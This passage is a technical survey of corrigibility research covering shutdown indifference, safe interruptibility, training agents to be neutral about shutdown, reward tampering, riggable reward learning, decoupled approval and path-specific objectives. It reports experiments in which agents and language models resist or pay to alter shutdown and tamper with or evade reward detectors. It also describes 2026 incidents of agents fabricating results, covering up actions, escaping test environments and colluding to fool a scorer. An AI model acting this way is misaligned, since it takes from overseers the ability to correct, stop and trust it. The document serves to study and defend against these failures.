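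The last goal, *seamless transition*, is the closest to Armstrong's original scheme. The agent pursues a reward $R$ up to time $t$ and then switches to $R'$, without trying to hasten, prevent or prepare for the switch. At the switch it receives a corrective reward

$$C = V^*(R,h_{t+1}) - V(R',\pi_A,h_{t+1}),$$

where $V^*$ is the best expected value it could have had under $R$, $V$ is the value that it expects under $R'$ with its own policy $\pi_A$, and $h_{t+1}$ is the history so far. In the concert example, the correction takes away the money the robot could expect at the bar from each wristband that it gives out. It therefore gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and later serves whoever has one.

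This method doesn't need an unriggable event, but it needs estimates of both values at the moment of the switch, and these must come from the agent's own model of the world, even if that model is wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the correction isn't stable, because the agent would expect neither to gain nor to lose by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value under $R'$, which gives the agent a small reason to keep the correction. Armstrong had a similar concern in 2010 about an AI that rewrites itself. He expected it to replace one indifferent utility function with another, but didn't think designers could take this for granted.

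### Safely interruptible agents

Orseau and Armstrong studied a different setting in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), where an operator repeatedly takes over from an agent while it is learning. These interruptions change what the agent experiences, so it may learn to avoid them without reasoning about a button.

For example, a robot can work in room A, where a finished job is worth 10, or in room B, where it is worth 8. In room A, an operator interrupts half the time and makes the robot stand idle, which earns nothing. A learning algorithm called SARSA estimates the value of going to a room from what the robot actually does next. Its estimate for room A averages the finished jobs with the interruptions and comes to 5, so the robot learns to avoid the operator by going to room B.

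Q-learning uses a different estimate. After an action $a$ in state $s$ leads to a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, it moves its estimate of the action's value towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of taking action $a'$ next and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The maximum is over everything the robot could do next, so it makes no difference that the operator made it stand idle. As long as the robot gets to finish the job often enough to learn its value, its estimate for room A is 10. Q-learning is "off-policy", which means that it learns the value of the best behaviour from data that some other behaviour produced. The loss from an interruption never enters its estimates, so there is nothing to compensate. SARSA can be repaired by using the action that the agent would have chosen itself instead of the one that the operator imposed.

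Leike and colleagues tested safe interruptibility in a small grid in 2017. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, allowed the shutdown, while A2C learned to resist it. A2C is a policy gradient method, which directly reinforces whatever behaviour earned the most reward, and in its training runs that included avoiding the interruption. This is a serious limitation, because developers commonly train language models with policy gradient methods. Thornley and colleagues also point out that safe interruptibility only ensures that the agent is never rewarded for avoiding shutdown. The agent could still generalise badly and resist shutdown once in use.

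### Thornley's alternative

Utility indifference balances the two outcomes exactly, so a small bonus for either one makes the agent prefer it. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, proposes an agent in which no bonus would create such a preference. The agent has preferences only between trajectories (complete courses of events) with the same time until shutdown, a condition Thornley calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST).

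"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Suppose a POST agent can either collect a coin worth 2 and shut down early, or collect a coin worth 3 and shut down late. It chooses at random, and it still does so if the early coin is worth 2.1. No single utility function can represent such an agent, because two options with equal utility would stop being equal once one of them improved. Thornley and colleagues see this as the way around several theorems which show that agents often have incentives to cause or prevent shutdown, since these theorems all assume that the agent can rank every pair of options.

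An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be no use to anyone. But outside a toy environment, an agent rarely chooses between certain futures. Each option is a lottery over many trajectories. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, cite a proof that POST and some further conditions imply a rule called Neutrality+. If two lotteries give some probability to the same finite set $L$ of lengths, the agent chooses the one with the higher score, where the score of a lottery $X$ is

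$$S(X) = \sum_{l\in L} u(X\mid l)$$

and $u(X\mid l)$ is the agent's utility for $X$ given that shutdown comes at length $l$. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear, so the agent gains nothing by changing them.

We can apply this rule to the table above by treating a press as the short length and no press as the long one. Doing nothing scores 10 + 1 = 11 and disabling the button scores 9 + 0 = 9, so the agent doesn't disable it. Preparing for shutdown scores 14.8, so this agent prepares, unlike the compensated agent. Building the helper that ignores the button scores −89.5, so the agent doesn't build it. These results are close to those of causal indifference, which also gives fixed weights to the two cases. One of the failures remains, because maintaining the button scores only 10.8 and the agent still won't do it. The result for the helper depends on the agent sharing the designers'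 view of what happens after a press. An agent that liked the helper's work would have a reason to build it.

The step from random choice in training to neutrality in the wider world is the least certain part of the proposal. In an argument they call "somewhat speculative", Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that chooses at random between lengths, then gives something up to change the odds, to someone who decides by flipping a coin and then pays to bias it. They expect training to remove such wasteful behaviour. The argument also assumes that resisting shutdown always means giving up something the agent would keep if it allowed shutdown in an otherwise similar way.

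### Training agents to be neutral

To train an agent to satisfy POST, Thornley and colleagues put it in the same environment many times and give it less reward for choosing a length that it has chosen often before. They call each run a mini-episode and the whole series a meta-episode. In mini-episode $i$, the reward for a coin worth $c$ is

$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\left(\frac{c}{m}\right).$$

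Here $N$ is the number of earlier mini-episodes in which the agent chose the same length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $m$ is the most the agent could collect at that length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in each of the first four mini-episodes. In the fifth, the exponent for the long trajectory is 4 − 2 = 2, which multiplies the reward by 0.81. The exponent for the short trajectory is 0 − 2 = −2, which multiplies the reward by about 1.23.

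An agent with a memory could alternate between lengths, so the experimenters keep it from knowing what it did in earlier mini-episodes. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy chooses a length at random each time and then collects as much as possible. They call this reward DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories.

They tested DReST on simple agents in small grids. In the main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent enters a cell that delays shutdown by four more. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 within four steps, or one worth 3 with the extra time. "Usefulness" is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. "Neutrality" is the entropy of its choice of length. With two lengths, neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. After 131,072 mini-episodes,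 ten agents trained with an ordinary reward nearly always delayed shutdown, while ten DReST agents did so about half the time. The DReST agents became useful about as quickly as the others.

Designers of more advanced agents may not know $m$, so Thornley and colleagues also ran experiments that left it out of the reward. These used another grid, where one coin was worth 1 and the other's value varied between experiments. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. An agent that chooses one length about 89% of the time scores 0.5, but they argue that the reasoning about the coin flip holds even when the choice is biased.

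These agents used lookup tables and trained on the same grids they were tested on. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids using the PPO and A2C algorithms, then tested them on 200 grids with new designs. They also fine-tuned a language model on written descriptions of similar grids, each with five possible actions.

| Agent | Test | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, ordinary reward | Same grid | 0.936 | 0.199 |
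| Lookup table, DReST | Same grid | 0.900 | 0.995 |
| Neural network, DReST with PPO | New grids | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Neural network, DReST with A2C | New grids | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model, DReST | New prompts | 1.0 | 0.96 |

The neural networks were 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) more useful than networks with an ordinary reward, perhaps because choosing randomly kept them from memorising the training grids. Their neutrality was less impressive, since a score of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one of two lengths about 79% of the time.

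None of these tests shows whether an agent would pay to influence its own shutdown, which is what matters for safety. A later summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* includes such a test with two language models, which an accompanying post identifies as Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before training with DReST, Qwen paid to change the time of its shutdown with an average probability of 0.62, and Llama with one of 0.42. Training lowered these figures to 0.30 and 0.23. Paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts for both models before training, and on 1% or fewer after it. This change is encouraging because the models had never trained on choices of this kind, but they still paid about a quarter of the time, whereas a neutral agent would never pay.

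### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that POST makes agents give up too much. In his example, a run lasts two steps, but the agent can extend it to five and collect a second coin. An ordinary agent extends the run, but a neutral agent does so only half the time, however much the second coin is worth. The neutral agent still gets the top score for usefulness, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length. Thorstad compares this to refusing to pay your taxes because you would rather keep the money whether or not you go to jail, which ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely.

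The same loss occurs in the grid with coins worth 2 and 3. An agent that always delays shutdown collects 3, while a neutral agent collects 2.5 on average. If the second coin were worth 100, the figures would be 100 and 51. Cullen and colleagues accept that the expected number of coins would be closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness, but they reject it as a measure because an agent could score well on it only by preferring longer runs, and such an agent might resist shutdown. The loss in these grids therefore follows from the property they want. It is unclear how large the loss would be in practice, since an agent that follows Neutrality+ would still work efficiently for however long people let it run.

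Thorstad also questions whether this drawback is necessary. Thornley has a theorem that an agent will reliably try to cause or prevent the button press if it has a preference between what happens with the press and what happens without it. The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad adds a human who can first ask the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will not regard defying the request as equivalent to obeying it. He compares this to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

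He finds some support in an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions included how to comply.

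These models had little reason to defy a clear request, so the results don't show what an agent with a strong goal of its own would do. Thornley and colleagues intend neutrality as a second line of defence for agents whose goals have turned out wrong, and such an agent may disregard requests. Their proposal assumes that neutrality is easier to instil than good goals, which they think plausible because neutrality is much simpler to specify and reward.

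## Indifference to the agent's own reward function

The methods for off switches all assume that the agent's reward comes from the function its designers chose. In practice, that function and any compensating term the designers add to it are code on a computer. An agent that can access this code may get more reward by changing it (reward tampering) than by doing its job.

### Why an agent would tamper

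Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw the problem as a causal influence diagram. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at step $t$, $A_t$ the agent's action, and $\Theta_t$ the reward function running at that step. The reward is $R_t = R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, so it depends on both the state and the function. If the agent can reach the function, two paths lead from its first action to the next reward:

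$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2.$$

The designers want the agent to earn its reward by improving the state. But the path through $\Theta_2$ admits an instrumental control incentive on the reward function, and an agent that maximises total reward will use whichever route yields the most. The incentive disappears only in special cases, such as when the function already gives every state the maximum reward.

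The paper's example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two numbers, each +1 or −1, set the rewards for a rock and a diamond. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the reward function starts with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent passes the user, both numbers change to what the user intended. If it steps on the tile that holds a number, that number changes sign. The best plan for an ordinary agent is to set both numbers to +1 and collect everything. Walking around the user to avoid the correction would also count as tampering, because the designers were relying on the agent to pass by.

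Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to find a way around most defences, such as isolating or encrypting the program, so they look for designs in which the agent gains nothing by tampering.

### Scoring the future with today's function

One such design is current-reward-function optimisation, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on agents that can rewrite any part of their own code. At step $k$, an ordinary agent maximises

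$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

where $m$ is the last step. The new agent maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The agent predicts future states and scores them all with its current reward function. Suppose that two rocks and one diamond are within reach and only the final step counts. If the agent changed the diamond's reward from −1 to 1 and collected everything, the altered function would give it 3. But the current function gives that outcome 2 − 1 = 1, and gives 2 for collecting only the rocks, so the agent leaves the diamond's reward unchanged.

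The agent repeats this calculation at every step with its current reward function. If somebody changes that function, the agent may push rocks into the goal area and later push them out again. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency, and how the agent behaves depends on whether it takes this inconsistency into account.

A "TI-considering" agent takes into account that its later actions will serve its later reward function. This adds the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, where the current reward function determines $R_3$. The agent therefore has an incentive to preserve its reward function, because a changed one would lead it to act against its present goal. In the grid, it walks around the user and gathers rocks.

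A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as though its current reward function will guide all its later actions. This removes the path, and with it the incentive to influence the function. The agent neither avoids the user nor changes the numbers, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended, partly because the user's tile is directly below its starting point. An indifferent agent also has no reason to seek correction, so if the user were in a far corner, it would presumably keep collecting rocks.

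The two learning algorithms from the work on interruptions may differ in the same way. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore later changes to the reward function, while some variants of SARSA may take them into account.

For the TI-ignoring agent to be indifferent, its reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and the reward for a state must not depend on which function is running when the agent reaches it. The first condition could fail if other agents can read the function, since the agent might then rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. For preservation to be a TI-considering agent's only motive, the function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

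The drawback of indifference is that the agent doesn't defend its reward function against accidents. If a disk error is about to flip one of the numbers, or an outsider is about to overwrite the program, a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to prevent it, even if it easily could, and afterwards it will pursue the corrupted goal. The agent that let its shutdown button rust had the same fault. A TI-considering agent would protect the function, but it would also protect it from the user. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more to guard against accidents or to let the user make changes.

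### Fooling an intact reward function

An agent can also corrupt the input to its reward function without changing the function itself. In another version of the grid, the reward function's only input is the image from the agent's camera, and the agent can add fake diamonds to that image. Current-reward-function optimisation doesn't remove this incentive, because the current function would also reward the fake diamonds.

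One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Bill Hibbard, is to base the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the world. An agent with a good model for predicting what it will see still knows where the real diamonds are after it tapes a photograph to its lens. The model also needs protection, so the agent should plan as though its current model would guide its later actions. The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. If the function misinterprets some beliefs, the agent may be able to earn reward by coming to hold them.

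### Learning the reward function while acting

Designers often train a reward function on feedback from people instead of writing it by hand. If training continues while the agent is acting, the agent can influence what the function becomes. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to do this, but it also does not prepare for a correction it can predict. An agent that treats its reward function as unknown can prepare for several possibilities.

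Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, ask when such an agent is really learning and when it is choosing its own goal. They describe a learning process $\rho$ by the probability $P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$ that it gives to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h_n$ of actions and observations. Averaging the functions with these probabilities gives the expected reward function $e_\rho(h_n)$. The process is *unriggable* if, starting from any partial history $h_m$, the quantity

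$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Here $\xi$ is a probability distribution over the environments the agent might be in. The agent can still learn, but it can't push the average result towards a function that is easier to satisfy. The same idea appeared in the concert example, where the robot could rig who got a wristband.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on the environment. There must be a rule $\eta$ that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment $\mu$, such that

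$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R\mid \eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi).$$

The agent's actions then affect only how much it finds out about which environment it is in, and so about its reward function.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal that parent names. The banker reward function gives 10 for being a banker, and the doctor reward function gives 1 for being a doctor. If the parents are certain to agree, the child learns the same answer from either one, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the odds are even whomever the child asks. It is still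 influenceable, because the parents may disagree, and the child's choice of parent then decides the goal.

Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a small grid, with money one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, it gives equal weight to the two reward functions. They trained agents with Q-learning, treating the mother's answer as correct, and compared the ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" one that pursues whatever goal it would have learned by going straight to the mother.

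| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | Reward under the correct function | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
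| Sure to agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the ordinary agent doesn't ask because its model of the world is good enough to predict the answer, and asking would leave it with the doctor's reward function, under which it could earn very little. In the first row, it makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it could have predicted, because only a real answer counts.

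A riggable process can even lead the agent to accept a certain loss. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother loses the agent one point under both reward functions. The agent still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, and that any riggable process can lead to one if the reward functions are suitably relabelled.

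An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. Each function has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

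Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Conversely, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward functions. The two processes lead to the same behaviour, including the swap at chess, so an uninfluenceable process can still be a bad one. Whether it is depends on the rule that connects the environment to the reward function. For the child whose parents answer independently, the equivalent uninfluenceable process sometimes assigns one and a half times the banker's reward function minus half the doctor's, which neither parent meant.

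### Asking what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues use the same kind of counterfactual as the second agent in the grid to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They give the example of an agent that must maximise a reward function written in an envelope. If the agent must maximise whatever function somebody will write there an hour from now, it can write its own. If it must maximise the function that somebody *would have* written had nobody turned the agent on, writing its own is useless, because its message gives no information about what would otherwise have been there.

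As with the wristbands, this requires a sensible default policy and a good model of its consequences, and the agent may ignore a genuine correction that nobody would have made in the imagined case. Everitt and colleagues also consider having the agent treat people's feedback as evidence about a fixed, hidden reward function. But the designers then have to specify how the feedback relates to what people want, including feedback the agent has tampered with, and the agent can't check this from experience because it never observes the hidden function.

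Both options leave the agent with an incentive to gain information. This is usually welcome, though an agent might act on it by forcefully interrogating its user. The main drawback is reduced flexibility. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers must settle a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but ignores possible changes to the learning process itself. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process, and the agent has no reason to resist.

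### Decoupled approval

These designs concern what an agent plans for. Reinforcement learning can also produce tampering without planning, because the learning algorithm strengthens whatever actions came before high feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) therefore changes which action gets credit for the feedback.

A supervisor gives the agent approval, a number for how good an action is with all its later consequences taken into account. The agent can then simply favour the action with the highest approval at each step, without planning ahead. In state $s$ it draws two actions independently from its policy $\pi_\theta$. It carries out one of them, $a$, and asks for approval of the other, $k$, which is the query. It then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

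$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\tilde d$ is the feedback that reaches the agent. Positive feedback makes the query more likely in future and has no direct effect on the action the agent carried out. In ordinary learning, $a$ and $k$ are the same action.

For example, suppose that working deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback comes back. An ordinary agent receives 1 after working and 10 after tampering, so it learns to tamper. A decoupled agent that carries out each action half the time receives the extra 10 in half of all cases, whichever action it queries. Its feedback therefore averages 1 + 5 = 6 for queries about working and 0 + 5 = 5 for queries about tampering, so working still averages 1 more than tampering.

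The two independent draws work much like those in Olah and Taylor's rule.

The guarantee holds only if the corruption adds the same amount to the feedback on every query. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for "self-aggrandising" actions, which raise the feedback only for queries about themselves. An example would be the agent persuading its supervisor that persuasion is good. The approval must also be accurate to begin with, and actions may be harder to judge when nobody sees them carried out.

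They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built for studying tampering. REALab stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw like any other object. In an ordinary simulator, nothing in the simulated world can affect the channel that delivers the reward. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each, then unlocks a door to reach a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent saw ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

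| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

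The last row shows roughly how often an agent disturbs the blocks when it has no incentive to, and the better of the decoupled agents matches that rate. Much of the improvement comes from approval alone. Agents with ordinary approval tampered when they happened to pass the blocks while collecting apples, but they didn't seek them out. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half.

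The detector illustrates how removing an incentive differs from policing behaviour. It was a neural network trained to recognise tampering. When Uesato and colleagues tried it on an ordinary agent that hadn't trained against it, the detector cut short 98% of episodes. An agent that did train against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The decoupled agents got no penalty for tampering.

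However, the decoupled agents got their approval from an unusually good supervisor, a network that had already learned the task with a secure reward. They also trained for about 100 million steps, far more than any person could supervise. Uesato and colleagues hope that better learning methods will reduce this number, but their experiments don't show how decoupled agents perform with limited or mistaken human feedback.

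### Holtman's recipe

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) turns indifference into a general procedure. The agent keeps a model of its actual situation, called the *learning world*, which supplies its data, and a deliberately altered version of that model, called the *planning world*. It works out the best action in the planning world and takes that action in reality.

To follow the recipe, the designers first add a record of the agent's observations to the learning world so that the agent can learn from them. They then draw a planning world based on what the agent learns, marking its decisions and rewards. Next, they find every path from a decision to a reward that passes through the protected variable, and delete or re-route arrows until no such path remains. Finally, they use both diagrams together to define the agent.

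Holtman applies this to an agent that makes paperclips and has an input terminal where people can send it a better reward function. The agent can make 10 paperclips now, or use its first step to enter a function that gives a reward of $10^{10000}$ on the next step. If it plans in an accurate model, it takes over the terminal. The reward is so large that the agent would fight the people guarding the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning.

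In the altered model, the arrows to the later rewards start at the terminal's present signal instead of its later signals. Holtman also deletes the arrows from the signals to the agent's actions, so the imagined agent never responds to an update. Entering the enormous function now adds nothing to the next reward and means making 10 fewer paperclips, so the agent makes paperclips. When a real update arrives, the agent builds its next plan around the new function. This is the TI-ignoring design expressed as an edit to a diagram, but the same edit could protect other variables.

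Holtman tests for indifference by replacing whatever determines a variable with any other mechanism and checking whether the agent's expected utility in the planning world stays the same. Passing this test is a stricter requirement than having no instrumental control incentive. An agent whose output depends on the weather would fail the test for that variable even if it could not influence the weather.

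The protection covers only the variable the designers chose, which here is the signal. The terminal is also made of useful metal, so the agent might take it apart for spare parts or turn it into paperclips. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a steady supply of scrap nearby. The agent could still turn the terminal's metal into paperclips, but doing so would not be worthwhile.

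The altered model can also distort the agent's view of people. In the planning world, the terminal has no effect, so the people there can't correct the agent. In one of Holtman's simulations, they end up physically attacking the agent, and the real agent acts on plans made for that conflict. Cutting too many arrows also makes an agent useless. For example, an agent with every reward deleted would be certain to be indifferent to everything, but it would have no reason to do its job.

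The recipe also assumes that the agent plans with an explicit model that represents the protected variable separately. A large neural network trained end to end doesn't come with a diagram of such a model, so designers would have to find the right arrow before they could re-route it.

### Evidence from recent models

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues wrote that most agents lacked the ability to tamper seriously with their rewards. More recent systems have tried to deceive the programs that score them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in May 2026 on 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models. The incidents included fabricated results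 and attempts to cover up what the agents had done, but also escapes from test environments and other behaviour that needn't involve a score, so the total doesn't measure how often models interfere with their scoring.

In August, METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had worked together for days to trick the scorer into accepting cheats (summarised in Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), an attack on the AI company Hugging Face became part of this effort, though the investigators relied heavily on one of the models involved and couldn't rule out that it had deceived them.

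These findings do not show what caused the behaviour. METR wants investigators to find out what motives drove such incidents and how training and the conditions of use produced them. The cause matters because the remedies above change what an agent can gain by tampering while it learns or plans. Uesato and colleagues point out that even an agent whose training never rewarded tampering might generalise unexpectedly and tamper later.

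## Indifference to people's positions and preferences: path-specific objectives

A recommender system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by learning what its users like or by making their tastes easier to predict. Designers can't isolate people from the system, as they might isolate a reward function, because the system exists to interact with them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore change how the agent scores its actions. Under a path-specific objective, an action gets no credit for anything it achieves through the protected variable, in this case users' tastes.

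### Delicate and robust state

Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of the environment into a robust part, $S$, and a delicate part, $Z$. Robust state is anything designers can safely reward or penalise, such as how much bandwidth a video service consumes. Delicate state has two properties:

- It is *subtle*, which means that it is hard to specify a reward for.
- It is *manipulable*, which means that deliberate actions can easily bring about harm.

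A variable can be subtle for several reasons. Its values may have no ethical ranking, or it may be wrong to write one into a machine, as with political views. A ranking may exist that designers can't describe well enough. The reward may be clear but unenforceable, for example when the variable is the reward function itself, since an altered function might no longer penalize the agent for altering it. The reward may also be illegal, because an agent rewarded for moving the price of an asset could be manipulating the market. Designers may also leave a variable out on purpose because it is another system's responsibility, much as judges may have to apply the law without considering the political consequences.

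An agent that is indifferent to delicate state can still affect it by accident. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a variable that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily if someone presses the right spots but survives random fumbling and even use as a mallet.

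The paper also borrows a distinction from computer security, between protecting against accidents and protecting against deliberate attacks. Some websites make users type the name of a project before deleting it. This prevents accidents but doesn't stop an intruder, whereas a password would help with both. Path-specific objectives suit variables that are already protected against accidents but not against a determined agent.

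### Scoring an action without its effect on delicate state

Consider again the recommender that gets 10 clicks from political posts, which harden the user's opinions, and 6 from apolitical ones.

The path-specific agent scores an action $a$ in three steps. It first takes some default action $\bar a$, here showing apolitical posts, and works out what the delicate state would be if it did that. This value is the counterfactual $Z_{\bar a}$, and in the example it is "moderate". The agent then works out what would happen if it took action $a$ while the delicate state kept the value $Z_{\bar a}$. Finally, it adds up the reward. The result is

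$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that the agent expects to follow afterwards. With opinions held at moderate, apolitical posts score 6 and political posts score 4, so the agent shows apolitical posts.

The formula comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on path-specific effects, which measure how much a cause changes an outcome along selected paths in a causal graph. Strictly speaking, the objective is the difference

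$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}-\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\bar a},$$

which is how much better $a$ does than the default when its influence travels only along the permitted paths. The second term is the same for every action, so the agent can ignore it when choosing.

In an environment with many steps, $Z_{\bar a}$ is the whole future course of the delicate state. Holding it fixed amounts to deleting the arrows in the causal influence diagram that run from actions and from the robust state to the later delicate state. If the arrows from the robust state remained, the agent could change users' tastes indirectly, for instance by getting them to visit more often. With both kinds of arrow deleted, no path leads from the action to the delicate state, so there can be no instrumental control incentive on it. The edited diagram determines the agent's incentives because training rewards the agent for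 doing well in that diagram.

The arrows from the delicate state to reward remain, so the agent takes account of what users like when it chooses what to show them. It couldn't do this if the designers hid users' preferences from it.

Farquhar and colleagues say that such an agent does not *intend* to affect the delicate state. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines this word precisely. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for it, provided that action was also guaranteed to cause the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get it. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed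 anyway.

Ward and colleagues prove that their graphical test for intention is the same as the test for an instrumental control incentive. Their definition of intention captures what lawyers call direct intent, but not indirect intent, which covers side effects that the person knew were almost certain. A path-specific objective rules out only direct intent, so an agent could still show a user posts that it knows will harden the user's opinions.

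### Choosing the default

The agent's behavior depends heavily on the default action. If the designers of the recommender made political posts the default, $Z_{\bar a}$ would be "hardened". Political posts would then score 10 and apolitical posts 5, so the agent would show political posts. It would have no incentive to harden users' opinions, but it would harden them anyway, because it would choose posts as though those opinions had already hardened.

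Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the value that the delicate state would have had.

| Method | Where the value comes from | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | A simulation of what would happen under a trustworthy default policy | Designers can simulate the whole system well |
| State baseline | A rule for how the delicate state normally changes | Designers know its natural course |
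| Fixed state | The value before the agent acts | The delicate state changes little by itself |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled of the three methods and regard the other two as heuristics. Current-reward-function optimisation is a fixed-state method in which the delicate state is the reward function. Whichever method the designers choose, the estimate must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, because that would bring the incentive back. It also shouldn't depend on the policy the agent is currently learning, or the usual proofs that learning converges no longer apply.

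### The ice cream and the river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the shorter of two routes, beside a river. The person's position is the delicate state. The agent can take the long route, try the short one, or push the person into the river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
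|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward 1, end | Reward 1, end |
| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, end |
| Barge | Person falls in, reward 0 | Reward 0 |

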